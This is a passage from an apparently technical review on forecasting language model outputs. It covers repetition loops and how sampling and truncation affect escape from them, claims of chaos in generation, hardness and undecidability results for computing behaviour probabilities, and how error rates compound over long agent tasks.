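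### Loops that deepen

Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context, which raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the loop has a single exit and the temperature is 0.5, those gaps give escape probabilities of 33 percent, 0.9 percent and 0.07 percent. A run that doesn't leave a loop within the first few cycles is therefore likely to stay in it for a long time.

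Whether a model could stay in a loop forever depends on how its probability of escaping changes from one cycle to the next. If that probability were 10 percent in the first cycle and halved with each later one, the probabilities would add up to 20 percent, so at least 80 percent of runs would never escape. If it instead levelled off at 0.1 percent, every run would eventually escape, after about 1,000 further cycles on average.

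Farid finds that the gaps level off. A curve that flattens out fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia-160M. The margin is not large for GPT-2, but logits are bounded in practice, so the gap can't grow without limit. At any temperature above zero, plain sampling would therefore get these models out of their loops eventually. For a run of limited length, what matters is the temperature at which it has an even chance of still being in the loop after N cycles. If the gap has levelled off at Δ∞, this is approximately

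T = Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2).

The logarithm makes it fall slowly as N grows. For GPT-2, the median was 0.67 for one cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

Larger models had deeper loops. Across four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the median gap at which the loops levelled off rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature needed for a 50% chance of escape within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. All four models are small by current standards, and Farid lists the behaviour of larger ones as an open question.

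He also tried raising the temperature automatically whenever a loop began. For GPT-2 at a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated sentences were still in the context, so the model tended to return to them when the temperature dropped again.

A model can repeat itself in different words. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At temperature 0.2, no text contained an exact loop, but the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words. In 13 of the 18 runs, it did this until it reached the token limit. It reached an answer in 28 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance.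 The formula for escape probabilities does not cover such runs, because the context changes each time the model returns to the step.

For exact loops, though, a forecaster with the weights can calculate how long the loop will last. The text is known in advance while the run stays in the loop, so one pass through the repeated text gives every probability needed. Farid compared these calculations with actual sampling in 24 cases per model, and all the differences were within two standard errors. Predicting whether a run will enter a loop is harder. Farid asks whether this can be done from the prompt and the weights before the model writes anything, but he has no answer yet.

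### When truncation closes the exits

Plain sampling always leaves some chance of leaving a loop, but most programs also discard improbable tokens, which may include every token that would end the loop. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the most likely token when that token has a probability of at least 0.9. If every token in a repeated passage meets this threshold, and continues to meet it as the passage repeats, the run can never leave the loop. This is how truncation kept the model with the two tokens A and B in its loop.

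Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They repeated sentences and short pieces of structured text up to 200 times each and calculated the probability the models assigned to the next repetition. Under top-p 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under plain sampling. Because the researchers supplied the repetitions, these figures measure how hard loops are to leave, not how often models enter them.

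Lowering the temperature makes locking easier if the software applies temperature before truncation. At temperature 0.7, a token whose original probability was 0.823 becomes the only option under top-p 0.9. A fixed penalty on repeated tokens makes locking harder but doesn't prevent it. Subtracting 3 from the logit of the loop's token raises the probability it needs before the penalty from 0.9 to 0.9945, and after enough repetitions its probability may exceed even that.

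How often a model falls into a loop depends on the kind of text it is writing. When Chen and Wang let models write freely under default settings, none of Qwen3-4B's texts looped when the prompts asked for ordinary prose, and 7 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's did. When the prompts asked for structured output, such as lists of records, the rates were 21 percent for Qwen and 16 percent for Llama. A popular remedy called DRY penalises a token more heavily the longer the repeated passage it would extend. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it often misses loops in structured text, where these are close together.

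In 1,800 structured texts from five models, adding a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions reduced the number of loops from 167 with DRY alone to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero. A forecast of how often a model will get stuck therefore has to account for the software that chooses its tokens.

### Attractors across whole texts

Feedback also occurs when a user or a program sends a model's complete answer back to it. Suppose someone asks a model to paraphrase a paragraph, then to keep paraphrasing the result. In 2025, Z. Wang, Y. Li and colleagues found, according to Farid, that even when the model samples its tokens at random, the text settles into a cycle of two versions rather than moving further from the original each time. For example, "The shop shuts at six" might become "The store closes at 6 p.m." and then change back.

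Conversations between models form a similar loop, since each model's reply becomes part of the other's context. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when two copies of the model talked to each other without a task, the conversations usually turned to consciousness and then often to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The wording differed between conversations, but the subject became easier to predict as they went on.

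This makes later outputs easier to predict than early ones, which is the reverse of what usually happens in forecasting. Someone who knows that successive paraphrases alternate between two versions can predict the twentieth from the eighteenth, although the second may have been hard to predict from the first. A forecaster has to know that an attractor exists and which prompts lead to it, and so far that has required running the model many times. A new instruction or an unexpected message can also move a conversation out of the pattern.

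### What chaos would mean

Attractors bring different runs together, whereas chaos drives nearly identical ones apart. A chaotic system follows fixed rules without any randomness, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two copies start a tiny distance d(0) apart, then for a while their distance after t steps is approximately

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt).

Nearby paths separate if λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive and come together if it is negative. The distance between them can't grow forever in a bounded system, so λ describes only the period before that distance levels off.

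A positive exponent λ limits how far ahead anyone can forecast from imperfect measurements. An error of size δ grows to size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. With λ = 0.1 per token, an initial error of one in a million would take about 138 tokens to reach size 1. Reducing the initial error to one in a billion would extend the forecast only to about 207 tokens. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this kind of sensitivity in a simple model of the atmosphere in 1963, and it is why better instruments extend weather forecasts by only a few days.

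A prompt is a list of token numbers, so it can be copied exactly, unlike the state of the atmosphere, which can only be measured approximately. Running the same prompt with the same weights, arithmetic and random draws produces the same text, even if generation is chaotic. Chaos would matter for forecasts based on approximate information, such as a slightly different prompt or a run on a server that rounds differently.

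### What happened after tiny changes to a prompt

Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) tested how a reasoning model responds to very small changes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not make the runs differ. One of their prompts asked for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They made random changes to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, without changing its words. The total size of each change was between 0.00025 and 0.0005, about as small as the 16-bit arithmetic allowed. They compared the activations of the altered runs as the model wrote.

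About 90 percent of the pairs followed the same pattern. Both runs chose identical tokens at first, and the distance between their activations stayed small and sometimes shrank. When the runs then chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

Jaca and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a signature of chaos. As further evidence, they report that the activations stayed within a bounded region and that plots of when the activations returned to earlier values resembled those of known chaotic systems. When they examined the parts of the network separately, they found that attention and the feed-forward layers tended to enlarge small differences, while normalisation counteracted the growth. They repeated this part-by-part analysis on a second model, Phi-4-mini, but studied complete runs only on the first.

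Jaca and colleagues don't establish a Lyapunov exponent for generation, though. Exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly, and they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate. They suggest instead counting the tokens before two runs first diverge. They do report a fitted exponent of 0.993, but it describes how a change spreads through the layers in a single pass. A value close to 1 means that doubling the initial change roughly doubles its effect.

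Farid writes that the Lyapunov exponent for generation has not been measured. A table in the same paper marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues. The two statements are compatible because researchers have seen runs diverge without establishing an exponential rate. Farid also cites a 2026 study by Jones that found positive exponents over limited periods. However, the system Jones studied feeds an average of the possible next tokens back into the model instead of choosing one, so it varies smoothly and does not produce ordinary text.

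### Discrete tokens and the choice of distance

Tokens are discrete, so a text, unlike the position of a pendulum, cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the activations, such as one caused by rounding error on a server, changes the text only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. After that, the two runs have different contexts, and the difference between them is no longer small.

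Such a jump doesn't require chaos. A model might choose "yes" or "no" as its first word and then repeat that word forever. If the two words are almost tied, a tiny change to the prompt can turn an endless series of "yes" into an endless series of "no", even though each run is completely regular after the first word. To show chaos, researchers would have to find differences that keep growing step after step, rather than a single reversal at a near-tie.

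Jaca and colleagues compared runs from a prompt and an altered version of it, limiting the model's attention to a window of the most recent tokens and varying the window's size. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay. With medium-sized windows, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed a single output token. Both runs then had the same tokens in the window, and they never diverged. The difference had disappeared altogether, whereas in a smooth chaotic system a difference can become very small but doesn't normally vanish.

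Greedy decoding with exact arithmetic is not chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, because a run that never stopped would eventually repeat itself exactly. Each full context determines the next, and a window of K tokens allows only a finite number of contexts, so the run must at some point return to an earlier context and repeat from there. This matters little in practice, because the repetition might start only after an astronomical number of tokens. Computer simulations of the weather also have a finite number of states, and meteorologists still find the idea of chaos useful.

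The estimated growth rate also depends on how distance is measured. For the same pair of runs, Jaca and colleagues found that some measures rose gradually while others jumped at the first differing token. The separation was smoother when they compared the meanings of whole sentences instead of activations. The runs separated under every measure, and they take this as a sign of robustness, but the shape of the curve, which determines the growth rate, changed with the measure. In a smooth system, the usual measures of distance give the same exponent because researchers can follow a vanishingly small difference for as long as they like. Here the distance levels off soon after the first differing token, which leaves little growth to estimate a rate from.

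For most users, random draws affect the output more than tiny changes in the activations do. When Jaca and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, the structure they had interpreted as chaotic broke down in the last layer. Two sampled runs with different random draws usually diverge whether or not the system is chaotic.

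## Why the probability of a behaviour cannot in general be computed exactly

Two sampled runs of the same prompt usually diverge, so a forecaster may try to predict the probability of a behaviour, such as offering a refund, instead of the exact text. Computing the probability of one given text takes only one multiplication per token, but the probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it, and the number of such texts can grow exponentially with length.

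If truncation leaves two possible tokens at every step, there are 1,024 possible answers of ten tokens, and a computer can easily check them all. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years.

Some long sums can be computed quickly. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a billion has a billion terms, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total at once. To show that the probability of a behaviour can't in general be computed exactly, researchers had to show that no such shortcut works for every language model. Their proofs rest on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

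### Finding solutions and counting them

Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra unit of input doubles that number.

For many problems, checking a solution is easy but finding one seems hard. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula with n variables, each either true or false, and the question is whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2ⁿ.

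The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability and thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design are NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. The assumption that none exists is written P ≠ NP.

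A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P") if a fast method for it would let us quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. For example, a computer can quickly assign each worker to a different job they can do, but counting all the possible assignments is #P-hard.

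### A model whose length counts solutions

In April 2026, Pachet and Roy's *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* connected these problems to text generation with a simple construction. Take any formula with m variables and build a model that works as follows:

1. It writes m tokens, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They stand for false and true.
2. If these values make the formula true, it stops.
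3. If they don't, it writes one of two filler tokens, x or y, with equal probability, and then stops.

For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. The model can write six texts:

| First two tokens | Formula | Possible texts | Probability of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | false | 00x, 00y | 1/8 |
| 0 1 | true | 01 | 1/4 |
| 1 0 | true | 10 | 1/4 |
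| 1 1 | false | 11x, 11y | 1/8 |

The most probable texts are 01 and 10, which are the solutions. In general, a text that solves the formula has a probability of 1/2^m and any other text has half that. If we could find the most probable text, we could check whether it makes the formula true. If it doesn't, the formula has no solution. Finding the most probable text is therefore NP-hard.

The probability that the text is exactly two tokens long is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Multiplying by the four possible assignments gives 2, the number of solutions. With m variables,

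P(the text has m tokens) = number of solutions / 2^m,

so computing the probability of a given length is #P-hard. The difficulty comes entirely from the sum. The model's description is hardly longer than the formula, and each next-token probability takes at most one check of the formula.

Length is about the simplest property a text can have. The proof also covers requests such as a line of exactly twelve syllables, because counting tokens is the special case of counting syllables in which every token has one syllable.

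The construction also limits how closely the probability can be approximated. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, the probability of a 100-token text is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If it has none, the probability is zero. A method that estimated every probability to within a factor of two would have to distinguish these cases, so it would solve the satisfiability problem. Sampling can provide an estimate to within a few percentage points, which is far easier because both cases round to zero.

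Pachet and Roy call their contribution elementary. Their proofs make precise what researchers on text generation already assumed, that exact answers about whole texts are infeasible to compute. Ahmed and colleagues credit a paper by Roth with showing, already in 1993, that computing the probability of a given last word is intractable.

### Why a small memory makes the sum easy

The two-token model from the discussion of Markov chains, which repeats A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, escapes the problem. Suppose a text starts with A and we want the probability that two Bs in a row appear somewhere in it. We can keep three running totals:

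| Tokens after the first A | No BB yet, latest token A | No BB yet, latest token B | BB has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.083 | 0.152 |

Each row is computed from the one before. For instance, 0.83 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2. A hundred tokens take a hundred such updates, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts. This method, called dynamic programming, works because all texts in the same column have the same probabilities for what comes next. If two beginnings end in the same token and neither contains BB, we can add their probabilities and ignore their earlier differences.

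In the satisfiability model, the decision to stop can depend on every earlier token. We can merge two beginnings only if every possible completion gives the same result for both, and a difficult formula may have an enormous number of beginnings that can't be merged. The output of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can likewise depend on every earlier token in its window. "The customer is" may follow a page about a fraudster or a page about a loyal client, so we can't treat all texts that end in those three words as the same.

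Tracking the property alone isn't enough to compute its probability either. A text's length is a single number, but Pachet and Roy show that even the probability of a given length is hard to compute, because the model's memory of the text is unbounded.

### Questions about how a text ends

Sampling a continuation of a prompt is easy, but sampling is harder when something later in the text is fixed, because the correct probability of each earlier token then depends on everything that could come after it.

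Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Honestly" and half with "Briefly". A banned word appears in 90 percent of the "Honestly" answers and none of the "Briefly" answers. If a developer discards every answer containing the banned word, the "Honestly" answers left make up 5 percent of the original total and the "Briefly" answers 50 percent, so "Honestly" opens 5/55, or about 9 percent, of the remaining answers. If the software instead blocks the banned word whenever it would come up, "Honestly" still opens half of the answers. To get 9 percent while generating token by token, the software would need the probability, for each possible first token, that the banned word would appear later.

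*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that, unless P = NP, there are a fast model and a fast filter for which no fast autoregressive model has exactly the distribution of the filtered texts. In the proof, the model writes a problem followed by a guess at its solution, and the filter keeps only the texts with correct guesses. A fast autoregressive model of the remaining texts would give a problem a positive probability only if it had a solution. Anyone could then quickly find out whether a problem has a solution by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that state it.

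Rejection sampling avoids this problem by rerunning the original model until an answer passes the filter. The accepted answers have exactly the right distribution, even if nobody can compute it. In the example with the banned word, 55 percent of answers pass, so it takes 1.8 attempts on average to get one. If only one answer in a million passed, it would take a million attempts on average.

Kim and colleagues adapted their theorem from 2021 work by Lin and colleagues on the limits of autoregressive models. According to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), Lin and colleagues showed that some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute and are NP-hard even to approximate.

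Probabilities that are hard to compute can arise from text that is easy to write in another order. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of sentences like "The prime factors of 62,615,533 are 7,907 and 7,919". A program can easily produce these by picking two primes and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then factor it, and much of cryptography relies on nobody having a fast way to factor large numbers. If no fast method exists, then for long enough numbers the output of any ordinary autoregressive model is at a distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

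These results imply that a language model that computes each token quickly cannot match every distribution its developers might want, however well they train it. The results about sums instead limit what anyone can compute about a model that already exists.

### Carrying out any computation

The satisfiability model generates at most one token more than its formula has variables, so someone with enough time could compute the probability of a behaviour by adding up the probabilities of all the possible texts that show it. If the text can grow without limit, no general method can answer some questions about it, however much time is available. The proof uses the fact that a language model can carry out any computation when run in the right kind of loop.

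A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what to write, which internal state to enter and whether to move the head left or right, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any computer program described on their tape.

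*PENCIL* (2025) includes a direct translation of Turing machines into autoregressive generation. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one step of the machine. The translation preserves the number of steps and the amount of memory needed. But it uses an abstract rule for choosing the next token, so it doesn't show that an existing language model can follow such a rule.

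*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. Each step matches the symbols at the front of a string to a rule, adds the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol, the string "1 2 3" becomes "2 3 1" and then "3 1 2", so each symbol reaches the front in turn. With suitable rules, a string that rotates like this can serve as a Turing machine's tape.

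In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the proof on Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open model that others can check. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system with 1,857 rules, each of which takes two symbols as input. For each pair of symbols, they gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the rest of the input) containing all the rules, followed by the pair, and generated the answer by greedy decoding. The model returned the correct output for all 1,857 pairs. Every step of the universal machine uses one of these rules, so if each lookup is correct, a run of any length is correct.

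In this system, the model looks up entries in a table. The surrounding software moves through the string from the front and adds each answer at the end, which is not how a chatbot works. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, so the string can grow. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that if every step added exactly one symbol, the system could not carry out every computation.

The language model needs hardly any ability for this, since a system that chooses each token from only the previous three is also universal in the same kind of loop. Lewandowski and colleagues even got the result from small, untrained networks with random weights. They trained two other networks to translate the 1,857 rules into inputs and outputs that suited the untrained one. With internal lists of 64 numbers, this worked in every trial.

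The 2024 construction is also very slow. Moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps on a string of n symbols. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to the language model for one move. Little can therefore be inferred from universality about what a model does with ordinary prompts. A desktop computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and people can still predict what its calculator will display.

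### Why no procedure can always predict an output

Anyone with a procedure that could always determine correctly whether such a system would ever write a given output could use it to find out whether any given computer program eventually stops. They would put the program's description in the starting string, so that the system would imitate the program, and use the procedure to check whether the system would ever write the symbol that marks the end of the computation.

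Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If a program H could do this, we could write another program, C, that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. C would run forever if H's result was "stops", and stop if H's result was "runs forever". When C is run on its own text, it does the opposite of H's result, so H is wrong. H therefore cannot exist, and neither can the procedure for predicting the language model's output.

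Whether a system of this kind will ever produce a given output is undecidable. If the output does appear, running the system will eventually reveal it. But if it hasn't appeared after a billion steps, it may still appear later, and no general method can determine whether it will. We can settle many individual cases, though, for example by proving that a run has entered a loop it can't leave.

The argument applies only if the string can grow forever, but a deployed model has a limited context window and usually a limit on output length. Under greedy decoding with a limit of 1,000 tokens, running the model for at most 1,000 steps shows whether a given output will appear. Without a length limit, a greedy run with a fixed window eventually repeats itself, so whether the output will appear can still be determined in principle.

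The theorem of Zekri and colleagues implies that if a model with a fixed window samples from its full distribution and never stops, it will, with probability one, eventually produce every phrase that fits in the window. A forecaster would then need to know how often or how soon a phrase appears. For texts of limited length, the probability of a behaviour is a finite sum, which is computable in principle but may take far too long to compute.

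An agent that keeps notes in files and works for weeks comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because the text it works with can grow far larger than its context window. Its storage is still finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but checking every possible state of that storage is no more practical than solving an undecidable problem.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after n steps with much less work than carrying out the n steps. Repeatedly adding 3 to a number is reducible, because a single multiplication gives the result of a million additions. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Although the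 rule is simple, the sequence of colours the middle cell takes looks random.

Irreducibility is different from undecidability. A process that always stops after a million steps is decidable, since we can run it, but there may be no shortcut to its result. Irreducibility is also different from randomness, since Rule 30 involves no chance.

If language models were irreducible, predicting what a model would write would require about as much computation as running it. Universality gives this idea limited support. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need long computations. A universal system can run the programs that solve them, so no single method can predict all its runs in drastically fewer steps. This does not settle whether a shortcut exists for any particular prompt.

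With known methods, people usually have to run a language model to find out what it will write. However, there appears to be no proof that any trained language model is computationally irreducible on ordinary prompts. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of, and complexity theorists rarely manage this even for problems that are much simpler to state.

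Some outputs can be predicted with less computation than running the model takes. When a model is stuck in an exact loop, its next thousand tokens are easy to write down. When it reliably solves arithmetic problems, a calculator gives the final answer, though not the reasoning. Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This saves time because the much smaller model's drafts are often correct. But the tokens it gets wrong may be the ones that matter most, so it could predict most of the text and still miss the outcome.

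### How far the theorems reach

NP-hardness and #P-hardness describe how the work grows over an infinite family of problems. Pachet and Roy treat the model as part of the input, so their theorems rule out a fast method that works for every model in a large class, assuming P ≠ NP. One trained model with a fixed window and a length limit is a single finite case, and no theorem here rules out that its weights have some structure that makes a particular probability easy to compute.

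Hard cases could still arise from the prompts given to a capable model. A user could describe a logical formula, ask for random zeros and ones as values for its variables, and tell the model to stop early only if those values make the formula true. If the model followed these instructions reliably, the probability of a short answer would again be proportional to the number of solutions. A fast method that worked for all prompts would therefore have to count the solutions of large formulas. A method for ordinary prompts might never encounter such a formula.

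Computationally hard problems can often be solved in practice. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas from chip design with huge numbers of variables, because those formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit. The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas that lack such structure.

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, found a similar gap between the worst case and the usual case in language models. The same string can be split into tokens in many ways. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word, which can be split in 52 ways in all. Even the probability of a single string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, and their abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ of them. They prove that computing this sum is #P-hard in general and that finding the most probable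 split is NP-complete.

They then estimated the sum for strings from a set of science questions, using three models. The theorem still applies, but the sum for these strings was never meaningfully higher than the probability of the tokenizer's standard split alone. There are exceptions, such as "Hypnopaturist", for which one model gave the standard split 0.04 percent of the probability and another split 99.48 percent. The standard split is usually a good approximation because of how developers train their models, so anyone who relies on it has to check that it holds for the text in question.

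Behaviours such as rudeness add a second difficulty, because another neural network usually has to judge whether a text is rude. Ahmed and colleagues note that there is no known efficient way to break this judgement into steps that can be combined across many texts. Their method starts from a sampled text and replaces the language model with a simpler model of similar texts, which treats tokens as independent so that some sums are easy to compute. It also replaces the judging network with a linear approximation. The estimate can steer a model effectively, but it is exact only for the simplified model and covers only texts that resemble the sample.

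For short answers, a forecaster can sometimes put firm limits on a probability without completing the sum. Suppose a search through a model's most probable answers has covered 95 percent of the total probability, with refusals making up 30 percent and other answers 65 percent. The true probability of a refusal is then between 30 and 35 percent, whatever the remaining answers contain. This method fails for long texts, where even millions of answers may cover almost none of the probability, and for behaviours whose probability is smaller than the share the search has not covered.

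## How variation between runs changes with task length

Results on short tasks can help predict results on long ones, even when nobody can compute the exact probability of success. In March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that errors build up as a text gets longer. Later experiments confirm that models fail more often on longer tasks, though not always in the way he predicted. A further question from these experiments is whether repeated runs of a long task fail in the same way each time.

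### The compounding-error argument

Suppose every token has the same chance e of introducing an error that makes the whole answer wrong, whatever the other tokens are. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.001 of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

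Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the assumptions. The error rate stays constant, errors are independent of one another, and the model never corrects itself. They also turn the formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the formula predicts failure on long tasks only if the error rate stops falling.

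Allowing corrections changes the result more. Suppose that at each token, a correct text goes wrong with probability 0.001 and the model repairs a wrong text with probability 0.01. The chance that the text is correct at a given point then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or 91 percent, instead of falling towards zero. Some errors are final, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but reasoning models often notice a miscalculation and redo it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) leaves out corrections by assuming that adding tokens never brings a text closer to the correct one, so it doesn't cover a program whose later lines fix an earlier bug.

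Many tokens also have no effect on whether the answer is right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces LeCun's single error rate with two, one for k "key" tokens on which the rest of the text depends and a much lower one for the others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be correct. If only 20 tokens in a text matter and each has an error rate of 5 percent, the text is correct 36 percent of the time, almost the same as when 1,000 tokens matter and each has an error rate of 0.1 percent. The chance that a text is correct still falls exponentially with length if the number of key tokens grows in proportion, but it falls much more slowly if most of the extra length is routine work that follows from a few early decisions.

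Fatal errors can be very rare. In tests by Al-Khalili and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's greedy runs were right half the time, typically after more than 10,000 tokens. If every problem had the same error rate and no error could be repaired, that rate would have to be below about 7 errors per 100,000 tokens.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is easy and the model doesn't have to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning.

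All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, far higher than the error rate on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy may fall over a long task because models handle long inputs less well or because they imitate their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.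 A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may follow a history full of wrong sums with more wrong sums.

Self-conditioning makes runs of the same task differ more. Suppose the error rate is 1 percent per turn until the first mistake and 10 percent afterwards. In a task of 100 turns, a run that happens to make its first mistake at turn 10 will make about nine more on average, while one that makes its first mistake at turn 90 will make about one more.

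Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results rather than likely continuations, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier history also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

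Reasoning also lets models do more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave various models increasingly long lists of words whose values they had to add up, and recorded the longest list for which at least 80 percent of answers were right. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 words. These were leading models in 2025, and adding numbers is easier to split into independent parts than most long tasks. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping.

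### A half-life for AI agents

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It gives agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their success rates. The length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes.

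Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. An agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of three-hour tasks. The formula is the same as LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord suggests a similar reason for it, that a task may consist of many parts which all have to succeed.

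Ord's model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this would be 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15. Its 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50 percent horizon, or less than a minute. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 percent horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, rather than about three times shorter as Ord's model predicts. The agents therefore did worse on short tasks than the model predicts from their 50 percent horizons.

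In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The change followed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

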